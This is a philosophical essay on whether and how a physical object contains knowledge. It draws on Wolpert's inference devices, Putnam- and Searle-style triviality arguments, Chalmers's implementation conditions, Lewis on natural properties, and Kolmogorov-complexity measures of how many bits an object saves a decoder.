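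One could instead use the uncertainty of whoever finds the artifact. A finder who has narrowed the laws down to the same 1,024 candidates and trusts the inscription gains 10 bits by reading it, while one who already knows physics gains nothing. This gives sensible answers, but only relative to a finder. David Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, argues more generally that one can't speak of Shannon information, the kind defined here, without probability distributions, which reflect a specific agent's uncertainty.

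Even a finder's uncertainty doesn't help much with the tables, because ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth. Real people can be uncertain about such truths. As duck_master remarked, one can wake up with no idea what 384,384 × 20,201 is and learn from a calculator that it is 7,764,941,184. Formal theories of knowledge often have the same defect, known as logical omniscience, in which anyone who knows some facts must also know everything that follows from them. In Wolpert's example, someone who learns the product of two huge primes counts as knowing the primes, even without a computer to find them.

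### Knowledge as answering questions

Wolpert, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, also objects that these theories allow a rock on the Moon to count as knowing whether it is in sunlight, given a suitable choice of what he calls a knowledge operator, such as one based on the rock's temperature. He thinks this is wrong because anyone who really knows something can answer questions about it, and the rock can't. His own theory therefore starts from correct answers.

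Let U be a set of possible histories of the whole universe, all consistent with the laws of physics. Any physical quantity is then a function on U, because the history determines its value. An inference device is a pair of such functions. The question function X gives the question under consideration in each history, and the answer function Y gives the answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. (These are not the X and Y of the entropy formula.) The target Γ is whatever the questions are about, and it must take at least two values. Wolpert's definition of weak inference is:

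(X, Y) weakly infers Γ if and only if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a question *x* such that, in every history *u* with X(*u*) = *x*, Y(*u*) is 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ and −1 otherwise.

His smallest example has only three histories:

| History | X | Y | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| *c* | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Question 1 works as "is Γ equal to 1?" because the device's output is yes in *a*, where Γ is 1, and no in *c*, where Γ is 2. Question 2 works as "is Γ equal to 2?" because it comes up only in *b*, where the correct answer and the device's output are both no. So the device weakly infers Γ.

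Flint illustrates the definition with a robot vacuum cleaner that moves around a room for ten minutes. Its program can use a laser to check whether the nearest obstacle is in a given range: 0–1, 1–3, 3–10 or more than 10 inches away. X is the last range the program checked in a history, or a null value if it never checked any. Y is 1 if the result was yes, and −1 otherwise. Γ is the range the obstacle was actually in at that moment. If the sensor is always right, the robot weakly infers the range. A single history in which a dirty lens causes a wrong result prevents this, unless another question always gives the correct answer about that range. Histories in which the robot never checks the distance don't prevent weak inference.

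The definition doesn't refer to time, so it covers an answer given before the event (prediction), an answer given after it (observation), and an answer to a question posed only afterwards (memory). It also doesn't refer to probabilities or require a boundary around the agent. These features make it a serious candidate for the kind of definition Flint was looking for.

This account is less useful for the artifact. A target must take at least two values, so a device can't infer constants such as the laws of physics or the logarithm of 7. Without that requirement, a device would infer a law whenever it had a setting at which it always output "yes", and a machine that only prints "yes" would meet that condition. The artifact on its own also has no obvious question function. Wolpert's earlier paper, *Physical limits of inference* (2007), describes an observing device as an apparatus together with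 a scientist who interprets its display. Without the interpretation, he wrote, the display is only a meaningless pattern that happens to be physically coupled to what it measures. His example is a video of a falling tree, encrypted so that the scientist can't decode it. The scientist doesn't observe the fall by watching the video, although the recording depends on the fall as much as any other video would. But Wolpert then gives a hardware-only version in which the apparatus itself takes a question and outputs yes or no. This suggests that the scientist matters for the ability to turn states into answers, which a machine could also have.

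### Limits on every device

Wolpert proves that for every device there is something it can't infer. Let the target Γ be the device's own answer function Y, and consider the question "is Y equal to −1?". To infer Y, the device would need some question *x* such that, whenever *x* comes up, Y is 1 if Y is −1 and −1 if Y is 1, which is impossible. Similarly, nobody can correctly answer yes or no to "will you answer no to this question?".

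Wolpert directs this result against Pierre-Simon Laplace's imaginary intellect, which knows every force and position in nature and so can see the entire future. If the intellect is part of the universe, there is some fact about the universe that the intellect can't reliably predict, even if the universe is finite and deterministic. Unlimited computing power wouldn't remove this limit. A team of intellects with an overseer who chooses among them would face it too, because the team as a whole is a device with its own answer function.

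A second device might still be able to infer the first one's answers. Wolpert shows that two devices can't infer each other's answers if they are distinguishable, meaning that any question to one can occur in the same history as any question to the other. Suppose that two such devices, Alice and Bob, have answer functions Y₁ and Y₂ and can infer each other's answers.

1. There is then a question to Alice that works as "is Bob's answer yes?". Whenever it comes up, Y₁ = Y₂.
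2. There is also a question to Bob that works as "is Alice's answer no?". Whenever it comes up, Y₂ = −Y₁.
3. Because the devices are distinguishable, both questions come up together in at least one history. In that history, Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible because Y₁ is either 1 or −1.

These theorems affect any attempt to define what an object contains as whatever an ideal reader would correctly conclude from it. An ideal reader in the same universe as the object can't be infallible about everything, so the definition would have to specify what the reader is supposed to be good at.

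### Who does the inferring

To establish that an object contains knowledge, we need a condition that only knowledge satisfies. Weak inference is much too easy to satisfy. In the 2007 paper, Wolpert proves that for any target there is some device that infers it, and he acknowledges that a device counts as inferring the target even when its question seems to be about something else. Two errors can also cancel out, as when a scientist misreads a display that was itself wrong. Wolpert loosely describes weak inference as a necessary condition for saying that a device knows something.

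Flint gives an extreme example, a household camera that keeps the latest ten seconds of video. Let Γ be a resident's true level of sleepiness, from 0 to 255. Let X be the brightness of the top-left pixel at noon on a certain day, also from 0 to 255, and interpret a brightness of *x* as the question "is the sleepiness exactly *x*?". Suppose somebody outside the system has a perfect model, Z, that estimates sleepiness from an image. Define Y as 1 if the pixel's brightness equals Z's estimate for the image, and −1 otherwise.

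This pair weakly infers the resident's sleepiness. Each level of sleepiness has a corresponding brightness, and whenever the pixel has that brightness, Y is 1 if and only if the resident is at that level. Yet the camera has only stored pictures. All the inference happens in Y, which contains the model Z and also uses the pixel's brightness to select which level to test for. Wolpert's definition allows this because X and Y can be any functions of the history, provided that Y takes both values.

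The same construction works for the rock on the Moon. A pebble can lie to the rock's left or right. Left stands for the question "is the rock in sunlight?" and right for "is the rock in the dark?". Y is 1 if the pebble is on the left and the rock is warm, or if the pebble is on the right and the rock is cold. Otherwise, Y is −1. If the rock is warm exactly when it is in sunlight, the pair consisting of the pebble's position and Y weakly infers whether the rock is in sunlight.

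Wolpert also defines a stronger notion, physical knowledge, because a device could weakly infer the colour of the sky by always correctly ruling out a colour. To know the colour over some set of histories, the device must also answer yes to the right colour and no to the others within that set. The pebble passes this test too, because in the histories where the rock is in sunlight, the question on the left gets a yes and the question on the right gets a no. So Wolpert's claim that his theory doesn't let us credit the rock with knowledge needs a restriction on X and Y that his definitions don't contain.

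None of this affects the impossibility proofs, because if no device can meet a condition this weak, no device can meet a stronger one. But Flint wanted to find out whether a machine is modelling someone's state of mind, and a test that the camera passes is no use for that. In this report's terms, Y is a decoder, and Wolpert sets no limit on how elaborate it can be. Flint tentatively suggested considering how complex a circuit would have to be to compute Y.

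## Unrestricted interpretation: the argument that anything can be read as anything

Flint's camera and the pebble beside the moon rock pass Wolpert's test only because somebody supplied a function that performed the inference. If people may choose any decoder, they can read any message from any object. Philosophers call this a triviality argument, meaning an argument that every object represents or computes everything if interpretation has no limits. For an inscription, the argument can be written in one line of arithmetic.

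### A key for every stone

Pick eight grains in a row on the rock, and write 1 for a light grain and 0 for a dark one. Suppose this gives 10110010. In ASCII, a standard code for storing text on computers, the letter F is 01000110, and F is the first letter of a famous law of mechanics, F = *ma*. XOR is an operation on two bits that gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. XORing the stone with the letter, one position at a time, gives a key, and XORing the stone with that key gives back the letter:

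| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Stone | 10110010 |
| Letter F | 01000110 |
| Key (stone XOR letter) | 11110100 |
| Stone XOR key | 01000110 |

This always works, because for any string *r* and any text *t* of the same length,

*r* XOR (*r* XOR *t*) = *t*

The key 11110111 turns the same eight grains into an E, the first letter of E = *mc*². For a rock with eight million distinguishable grains, there is a key that yields a million letters of correct physics, another that yields a cookbook, and another that yields the same physics with every law wrong. The same is true of the artifact, once someone has turned its marks into bits.

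An obvious reply is that the physics was in the key and not in the stone. This is close to right, but mutual information doesn't support it. The one-time pad, a cipher, uses the same arithmetic. The sender XORs a message M with a random key K of the same length, which nobody ever uses again, and sends the result, C. Suppose M is equally likely to be any of the 256 strings of eight bits, and so is K, independently of M. Then M, K and C each have an entropy of 8 bits. Any two of them determine the third, so every pair has a joint entropy of 16 bits, and so do all three together. Therefore

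I(M;C) = 8 + 8 − 16 = 0

I(M;K) = 8 + 8 − 16 = 0

I(M;(C,K)) = 8 + 16 − 16 = 8

The ciphertext alone gives no information about the message, and neither does the key alone, but together they give all 8 bits.

If the rock's grains are random, making a key for the rock amounts to encrypting the text, with the rock as the pad and the "key" as the ciphertext. Someone who found the key without the rock would learn nothing about the text, so, measured by mutual information, the key contains no more of the physics than the rock does. But only the key depends on the text. If its maker had wanted an E instead of an F, the key would have been different and the rock would not. That dependence is a fact about how the key was made, and nobody could discover it by inspecting the bits.

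The encrypted disc is like the rock if its owner used a one-time pad. The disc alone then has no mutual information with the textbook, and a different key of the same length would decrypt it into a cookery book. It differs from the rock only in its history and in that somebody may still have the right key. An ordinary cipher is different because its key may be only a few hundred bits long, and almost every wrong key gives gibberish.

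### Putnam's theorem

Most of the literature on triviality is about objects that change, because it grew out of a dispute over whether a mind could be a computer program. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, as light and gravity reach a rock. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table specifying which state follows which. In Putnam's main case the automaton takes no input. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the construction, which goes as follows:

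1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because it is exposed to signals from natural clocks.
2. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and let *s*₁ be the set of all the total states it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. By step 1, these sets don't overlap.
3. Choose an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven steps, it goes through ABABABA.
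4. Define the physical state *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇", and *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆".
5. Pair *a* with A and *b* with B. During the seven minutes, the rock goes through *abababa*, just as the automaton requires.

Grouping the rock's states differently is enough to make it run a different automaton. If having a mind means running the right automaton, the rock has a mind. Putnam had founded this view of the mind, but he took the result as a reason to give it up.

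Putnam's clock times only pick out which physical states belong to *s*₁. The set itself stays the same, so, as Chalmers points out, critics who complain that Putnam's states change over time misread him. A better complaint is that the rock contributes almost nothing. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) replaces the rock with a counter, like a car's milometer, that never shows the same reading twice. To get the sequence *q*₁*q*₂*q*₃*q*₁*q*₂*q*₃, one labels readings 1 and 4 as *q*₁, 2 and 5 as *q*₂, and 3 and 6 as *q*₃. All the structure is in the labels, as all the physics was in the XOR key and the rock together.

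Putnam admitted that he couldn't extend the theorem to every automaton with inputs and outputs, since a rock may not have the right ones. He claimed instead that anything with the right inputs and outputs realises every automaton that has them. Chalmers illustrates how strange this is with two machines. One outputs zero whatever number it receives, and the other works out whether the number is prime but still outputs zero either way. On Putnam's claim, anything that realises the first machine also realises the one that tests for primes.

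### Searle's wall

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same form as the program. He adds that if the wall is big enough, it is running every program.

In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz follows the philosopher Jack Copeland in describing how to build the interpretation. Someone runs WordStar on a real computer, records the contents of its registers at each step, and then labels the successive states of parts of the wall to match the record. Copeland raised serious objections to this. All the computing happened in the other machine, and the labels are good only for the recorded period and can't be used to work out what the wall would have done if the user had pressed a different key.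 The labels serve the same purpose as the XOR key, which nobody can make without already having the text.

Searle thought that a stricter definition of computing could probably stop walls from counting as running every program, but that this would leave a deeper problem, which is that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". A carburettor is a carburettor because of its physical effects, so only some materials can be used to make one. But a state counts as a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it as one, and something is a sentence only relative to someone who uses it as a sentence. Searle compares this with finding natural objects shaped like chairs, which wouldn't function as chairs until somebody used them that way.

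The artifact's makers used its marks as sentences, so on Searle's view it has syntax relative to them, while the copy carved by erosion has only the right shape. But Searle grants that the shape is there to find and that it makes the object usable. Whether people can sit on a naturally formed boulder depends on the boulder and the human body, not on whether anyone calls it a chair. Searle's argument therefore counts against intrinsic syntax but not against the relational view, since an object may suit readers of some kind whether or not anyone uses it.

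### Structure without a given relation

We cannot do without symbols by saying that an object represents whatever has the same structure. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman showed why in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), which argues against Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman explains that two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that a relation holds in one system exactly when the corresponding relation holds in the other. For example, a sheet of dots can map a group of people if a line joins two dots exactly when the corresponding people know each other.

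Suppose four people each know exactly two of the others, so that their acquaintances form a ring. We can number any four grains on the rock and define "linked" as a relation that holds between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1, and no other pairs. These four grains then have the same structure as the group. A list of pairs is enough to define a relation, so any collection has every structure that its number of members allows. If we claim only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we are therefore claiming little more than that the world has enough things in it.

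Newman considers the reply that a relation defined only by a list of pairs is "fictitious" and that only real relations should count. He takes four events named *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and a fictitious relation that holds between *a* and each of the others. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links the same pairs, and it is not just a list. His opponent then has to say that some real relations are important and others trivial, and Newman sees no possible criterion for this when all we know about the relations is which things they hold between.

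That argument is convincing against Russell, but anyone holding the sheet of dots can also see that ink joins some dots and not others. Newman himself says that a statement about structure is informative when it concerns a definite relation given in advance. The ink lines are a visible candidate for that relation, and the four grains have none, though a reader still has to guess that the lines matter and the distances between dots don't.

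Stoica (2023), in *Are observers reducible to structures?*, makes a related argument within physics. Physicists can describe the same state of the universe using different sets of variables, and according to Stoica, the laws alone don't single out one set as the real one. An observer might remember a table in the corner of the kitchen. Under other choices of variables, the same state of the universe contains structures identical to this observer but with any surroundings at all. If every such structure were an observer, a memory would be no better than a random guess about the outside world. Memories are evidently better than that, so Stoica concludes that there must be more to an observer than structure.

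One could also conclude that the extra observers don't exist, because the variables that reveal them are contrived. Stoica replies that these variables are functions of the ordinary ones and so are equally real. One could say the same of Putnam's state *a*, since the rock really was in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇. It seems that being real is too easy a condition to meet, and that something else has to disqualify such states.

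### Transitions that would hold in other circumstances

Chalmers objects instead that Putnam ignores what the rock *would* have done in other circumstances. To run an automaton, a system that was in a state paired with P would have to go into a state paired with the successor of P, however it had reached the first state. Putnam matched the rock to only a single run of the automaton, which falls short in two ways. A slightly different gust of wind at 12:03 might have put the rock in a state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. And if the automaton's table has other entries, such as "C leads to D", nothing in the rock corresponds to them, because they never came up in those seven minutes.

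Chalmers then shows that both failures are easy to repair. Suppose the object contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in. His example of a dial is marks on a rock. We can label the odd clock states A and the even ones B when the dial is at 1, and label them C and D when it is at 2. The dial has been at 1 throughout, but if someone had turned it to 2, the object would have alternated reliably between C and D. Every transition in the table now matches one that the object makes or would make with the dial set differently. With enough dial positions and clock states, this works for any automaton that takes no input.

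So the demand for reliable transitions doesn't by itself defeat Putnam. Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, since each can only follow a fixed path. Adding input allows branching, but that alone doesn't block Putnam's argument either. If an object keeps a separate record of every sequence of inputs, an interpreter can label those records to match any automaton with the right outputs. So two people who behaved alike would run the same automata as long as each carried a video camera and a dial in a pocket.

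His solution is to use automata whose states have parts. Each state is a list of components, like the squares on a chessboard, and the next value of each component may depend on the present values of several others. A physical system runs such an automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and every combination of component values would lead to the right next combination. These conditions are very demanding, and they rule out labelling the total states one at a time, because changing one component while the others stay the same must also give the right result.

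False implementations are still possible, but they would be enormous. Each region would have to record the previous contents of every region, so with three components the records would triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers thinks even these imaginary systems shouldn't count, and suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

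This is a good answer to Putnam for real rocks. Against Searle, Chalmers adds that a system may run several automata at once and an observer may choose which one to talk about, but the observer does not decide whether the system runs a given automaton. Copeland had required that the labels not be made after the fact and that they support claims about what would happen in other circumstances. Scheutz, however, argued that a construction like Putnam's, which treats the object's boundary as the place where inputs arrive, could meet both conditions.

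### Bishop's clockwork robot

Bishop objects that transitions which never happen can't make the difference Chalmers needs. He starts from a machine Alan Turing described, a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless a brake holds it still. What the wheel does next depends on the brake, so the machine's state table branches. If we know the brake will stay off throughout, the branches disappear and the wheel just goes round. Putnam's construction can then supply the whole sequence.

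Suppose that a robot really experiences red when it looks at a red square, and that it does so because of the program it is running. The square stays in front of the robot, so the input never changes. We then delete the branches of the program that the robot doesn't enter, one at a time, until only a single fixed path is left. No deletion changes what the robot does. Bishop finds it implausible that the robot's experience would fade at some point merely because it lost a step it was never going to take. If the experience doesn't fade, the fixed path has it too, and so does any rock that follows that path under Putnam's labels.

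Chalmers replied that the stripped-down robot is no longer sensitive to its input and is only a clockwork toy. Bishop answers that a fault between the camera and the rest of the original robot could also leave it seeing a red square forever, and this wouldn't remove the experience either.

Whether or not this argument works for experience, it fails for information. Suppose a working clock jams at exactly three o'clock, so that it can no longer show any other time. At that moment its hands are in the same position as before and are still correct. But they no longer carry information about the time, because they would point to three whatever the time was. Possibilities that never come about can therefore affect what a state indicates, even if they don't affect how anything feels.

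### One device, two computations

Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock, but they don't always leave a single answer. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes an electrical device with two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, middle or high voltage:

| Inputs | Output | If 1 means above 5 volts | If 1 means above 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 5 volts | 5–10 volts | 1 | 1 |
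| Both below 2.5 volts | 0–2.5 volts | 0 | 0 |
| Any other combination | 2.5–5 volts | 0 | 1 |

With the higher threshold, the device outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. With the lower threshold, it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Neither interpretation requires grouping unrelated states together, and the device behaves reliably in all circumstances. Shagrir shows how to combine such devices into large machines that carry out two different computations of equal complexity. For example, a chain of four devices computes AND four times under one threshold, and AND, OR, AND, OR under the other.

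Shagrir accepts that the device "really" has three values and that AND and OR are two partial descriptions of it, but notes that both descriptions are still true. Looking at what the output does would not always settle which threshold to use. If the output drives an arm that moves only above 2.5 volts, the lower threshold seems to be the right one. But in another machine the arm might move slowly at middle voltages and fast at high ones, and we would again have to decide whether slow movement counts as movement.

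Fresco (2015), in *Objective Computation Versus Subjective Computation*, rejects the claim that every object computes every program but accepts that some systems have several computational descriptions. Fresco argues that this need not make computation relative to an observer, and that facts about information processing determine what type of computation a system performs. Shagrir's device supports the first claim, because once a threshold is stated, the device's voltages determine whether it computes AND, regardless of any observer's attitude. Given the problem with the arm, it is less clear that facts about information processing always determine which threshold applies.

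Texts are ambiguous in the same limited way. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, but this doesn't show that it can mean anything at all. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) calls for an algorithm that would take a physical system and identify the automaton, or automata, that it "naturally" implements. Allowing for more than one seems wise, but it is hard to say what "naturally" means here.

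### Natural properties and "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard example of an unnatural property. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green. Whether a word looks contrived depends on which words a person learned first. "Grue" may look contrived to us because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which is defined by swapping the two colours, would have to mention the date to define "green".

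The definition of Putnam's state *a*, like that of grue, joins unrelated pieces with "or". Chalmers mentions the objection that such states are unnatural, but sets it aside because he doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could rule them out. The distinction would have to be objective because whether something has a mind shouldn't depend on anybody's taste.

David Lewis was more optimistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, Lewis held that for any set of actual and possible objects, there is a property that exactly those objects have. Properties are therefore abundant, but only a few are perfectly natural. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, used this distinction against another of Putnam's arguments, about language. Putnam had claimed that an ideal theory could hardly be false, because there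 is almost always a way to assign things to its words that makes it true. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument.

Lewis, following G. H. Merrill, answers that some things are more eligible than others to be what a word refers to. He ranks the silver things above the metal things, followed by the green things and then the grue things. Even the grue things rank above the countless classes whose members have nothing in common. For Lewis, the correct interpretation balances making the theory true against giving its words eligible referents, so a theory can be false. He accepts that a word may sometimes have two equally good candidates, but he denies that nearly every candidate is as good as any other.

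Putnam objected that stating any constraint on interpretation just adds more sentences to the theory, and those sentences need interpreting too. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to *conform* to the constraint, not just make a description of it come out true. This seems right, and it matters for the objectivity of content. If some referents are better than others because of what they are like, then their being better doesn't depend on an interpreter's decision.

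The drawback is that nature has to contain the ranking. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls the position "anti-nominalism" because it takes classes to be real and also divides them into arbitrary and natural ones. Goodman instead favoured words with a long record of successful use in prediction. This approach needs no such division, but it brings back a community of speakers. Lewis also allows degrees of naturalness, which Chalmers doesn't consider in his brief dismissal. For Lewis, a class is less natural if it takes a longer chain of definitions to reach it from the most natural classes. This works only if nature determines where the chains begin, because for someone who started from "grue" and "bleen", "green" would need the longer definition.

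### An inscription has no transitions

Chalmers's reply doesn't apply to the XOR key. The key 11110100 gives a reading for each of the 256 possible rows of light and dark grains. If the last grain had been light instead of dark, the same key would have given a G. The reading therefore depends on the state of the stone in every possible case. It also meets the requirement for separate regions, because in a longer text each letter would depend on its own eight grains.

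The laws of nature determine which state of a machine follows which, and an interpretation of the machine has to fit that sequence. No such law connects one mark on a stone with the next. A carver can put any mark anywhere, and it will stay there, which is why Chalmers could use marks on rocks as his example of a dial.

Copeland's objection to labels made after the fact is stronger, but it needs some care, because people who decipher ancient scripts also fit their readings to inscriptions they have already found. However, scholars who work out a reading of hieroglyphs from some inscriptions can use it to make sense of others. The key for the first eight grains of the rock doesn't help with the next eight, so anyone who wants a second letter has to choose it first and then extend the key to produce it.

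Chalmers's suggestion of a uniform mechanism also has a counterpart in the rule that the same mark should have the same reading wherever it occurs. The XOR key, under which a light grain stands for 0 in the first position and 1 in the seventh, violates this rule. Suppose instead that each of the 256 patterns of eight grains must always stand for the same letter. A short text might still fit the rock, but in a text of more than 256 letters, some pattern must recur, and the text must have the same letter each time. A whole textbook would fit only by an extraordinary coincidence.

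This rule has two problems. It excludes the encrypted disc along with the rock, because a good cipher makes the same letter look different in different places. It is also easy to evade by Putnam's method. No two grains are exactly alike under a microscope, so one can define an "e-grain" as grain 4 or grain 19 or grain 23, and so on through the text. Every e-grain then stands for *e*.

To block this, one has to claim that light grains form a better class than e-grains. Lewis's constraint doesn't quite cover this, since it concerns what words refer to. The XOR key produces ordinary physics text, whose words refer to things like mass and force, which are as eligible as anything. The fault is in the step from grains to letters, so the constraint would have to apply to marks as well. A careful designer could help marks meet it by using, say, only deep and shallow grooves. But human writing would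 often meet it poorly, since a capital A and a handwritten *a* have little in common except that people use them for the same letter.

A criterion for decoders therefore has to allow some unnaturalness and set a limit on it. Lewis's chains of definitions would measure unnaturalness if we had a list of the most natural properties to start from. Without such a list, we could count the bits in the decoder. The XOR key, for example, has as many bits as the text itself. Or we could follow the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and measure how much computing the decoder leaves to the reader.

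## The length of the decoder

A decoder for the artifact could be far shorter than the XOR key for the rock, because a few rules about the carved marks would decode the whole inscription. This suggests that an object holds a text to the extent that a short decoder can recover the text from it. Leong's least complex frame was a similar idea, which Thompson made into an exact measure in a comment on Flint's first post.

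### How many bits the object saves

The measure uses Kolmogorov complexity. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, treat any computable function A from strings to strings as a programming language, and write K_A(*x*) for the complexity of a string *x* in that language. K(*x*) is the complexity on a fixed universal computer, which can run programs written for any other computer. The conditional complexity K(*x*|*r*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* from the input *r*. If *r* is a scan of an object, this program is the shortest decoder that gets *x* out of the object.

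Thompson proposed that the knowledge an object *r* contains about *x* is

K(*x*) − K(*x*|*r*)

which is known as the algorithmic mutual information. Suppose *x* is a physics textbook that someone has already compressed as far as possible, so that it is a million bits long and no shorter program produces it. Suppose also that 5,000 bits are enough for a program that finds the artifact's grooves, reads them as symbols and outputs the textbook. For the rock, no program does better than to contain the whole text and ignore the rock.

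| Object | Bits needed without it | Bits needed with it | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Rock | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The difference is the number of bits that having the object saves. This makes precise the complaint that the physics was in the key and not in the stone. It also penalizes the decoder that treats grains 4, 19 and 23 as the same letter, because the list of grains adds to the decoder's length.

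A short decoder for a long text is very unlikely to be a coincidence. There are fewer than 2^(*n*−*c*) programs shorter than *n* − *c* bits, and each outputs at most one string when given the rock. So fewer than one in 2^*c* of the texts of *n* bits have a decoder more than *c* bits shorter than the text. For *c* = 100, the chance of such a decoder is less than one in 10^30, provided that nobody chose the text by looking at the rock. This is a better reason to care about short decoders than a general faith in simplicity. *Universal prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) argues that a well-known attempt to justify such faith with Kolmogorov complexity fails. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) adds that simplicity is a property of form, so any link between simplicity and successful generalisation depends on interpretation.

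Thompson's measure also avoids the problem that facts which never vary have no entropy. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote Kolmogorov's remark that the probabilistic definition of information suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that its application to a novel is unclear. Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string. A statement of the laws of physics therefore has positive complexity even though the laws couldn't have been different, and access to an object can shorten the program needed to produce that statement.

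The encrypted disc scores well if its owner used an ordinary cipher, because the key adds only a few hundred bits to the decoder. If the owner used a one-time pad, the disc saves nothing. The erosion-carved copy of the artifact saves exactly as much as the original, because the measure depends on the scan and not on how the marks were made.

### Thompson's second thoughts

Thompson wanted to measure how usable information is. She set aside obstacles like a locked safe, since a map inside one still seems to contain knowledge. She also considered a go-kart that has driven around an area and recorded its sensor readings. Finding out where a left turn leads is harder from the readings than from a map, and she thought this was because extracting the answer takes a longer program.

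She withdrew this in a later comment, saying she had probably confused the length of a program with the time and memory it needs. A program that reconstructs the roads from the readings could be short and still run for a very long time. The same is true of Flint's rock in orbit. If its surface retains a million bits about human affairs, and a program of 50,000 bits could work backwards from the altered atoms to the events, the rock saves 950,000 bits, nearly as many as the artifact does.

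Thompson had also suggested averaging the measure over many cases, to exclude lucky marks like the dot on the map, but then found that the average is close to ordinary mutual information, which Flint had already rejected. Grünwald and Vitányi show that, in an appropriate setting, ordinary mutual information is the expectation of algorithmic mutual information. So the algorithmic version is new only for individual strings.

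*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse 2019) applies the same idea to machines, describing a computational interpretation as a pair of functions. One maps the states of a physical system to the states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to things one could do to the system. An interpretation is acceptable only if facts about what the machine would do in other circumstances have counterparts in the system. Among acceptable interpretations, Millhouse prefers the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. This criterion deals well with Putnam's rock, whose labelling gets longer with every step. It helps less with Shagrir's device, because the AND and OR interpretations are almost equally long. *Computation in Context* (2024) defends the rival view that a system computes only relative to a labelling scheme, though there can be non-arbitrary grounds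 for choosing one.

### What changing the computer can do

K(*x*) depends on the universal computer. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, limits how much. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

The proof starts from the fact that U is universal, so some program, called an interpreter, makes it behave like V. Any program for V can run on U if the interpreter is put in front of it, which adds only the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of LISP and Java. A LISP program that translates Java has a fixed length, so no string can be much more complex in LISP than in Java.

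The theorem also holds for conditional complexity. If both constants are 2,000 bits, switching computers can change each of the two terms in Thompson's measure by at most 2,000 bits, and so their difference by at most 4,000. The artifact would still save at least 991,000 bits and the rock at most 4,000. Scanning an object in a different format also changes the result only by a constant, as long as a program can convert each format into the other.

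Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that an object's complexity is "an intrinsic property of that object". If they are right, and the result carries over to what an object saves, then the artifact differs from the rock independently of any interpreter. But the theorem establishes only that some constant exists, and according to *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016), the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice.

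In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller shows how much a string's complexity can depend on the choice of universal computer. Given a string *s* of a million coin tosses and an ordinary universal computer, we can build a second computer that outputs *s* if its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with a 1, the second computer runs the rest of it as the first one would. The second computer is still universal, but the complexity of *s* is one bit on it and about a million bits on the first.

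A computer of the same kind can favour the rock. This one has the rock's million-bit XOR key built in. If the program is 0, the computer XORs any scan it receives with the key, and does nothing if there is no scan. If the program starts with a 1, it runs the rest as before. Producing the textbook now takes 1,000,001 bits without any object, 5,001 with the artifact, and one with the rock.

| Object | Bits saved on the ordinary computer | Bits saved on the computer with the key |
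|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 995,000 | 995,000 |
| Rock | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The rock now has a shorter decoder than the artifact. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which allows decoder lengths on two universal computers to differ by up to a constant, here about a million bits. For any finite object and any finite text, one can build a universal computer to produce either verdict.

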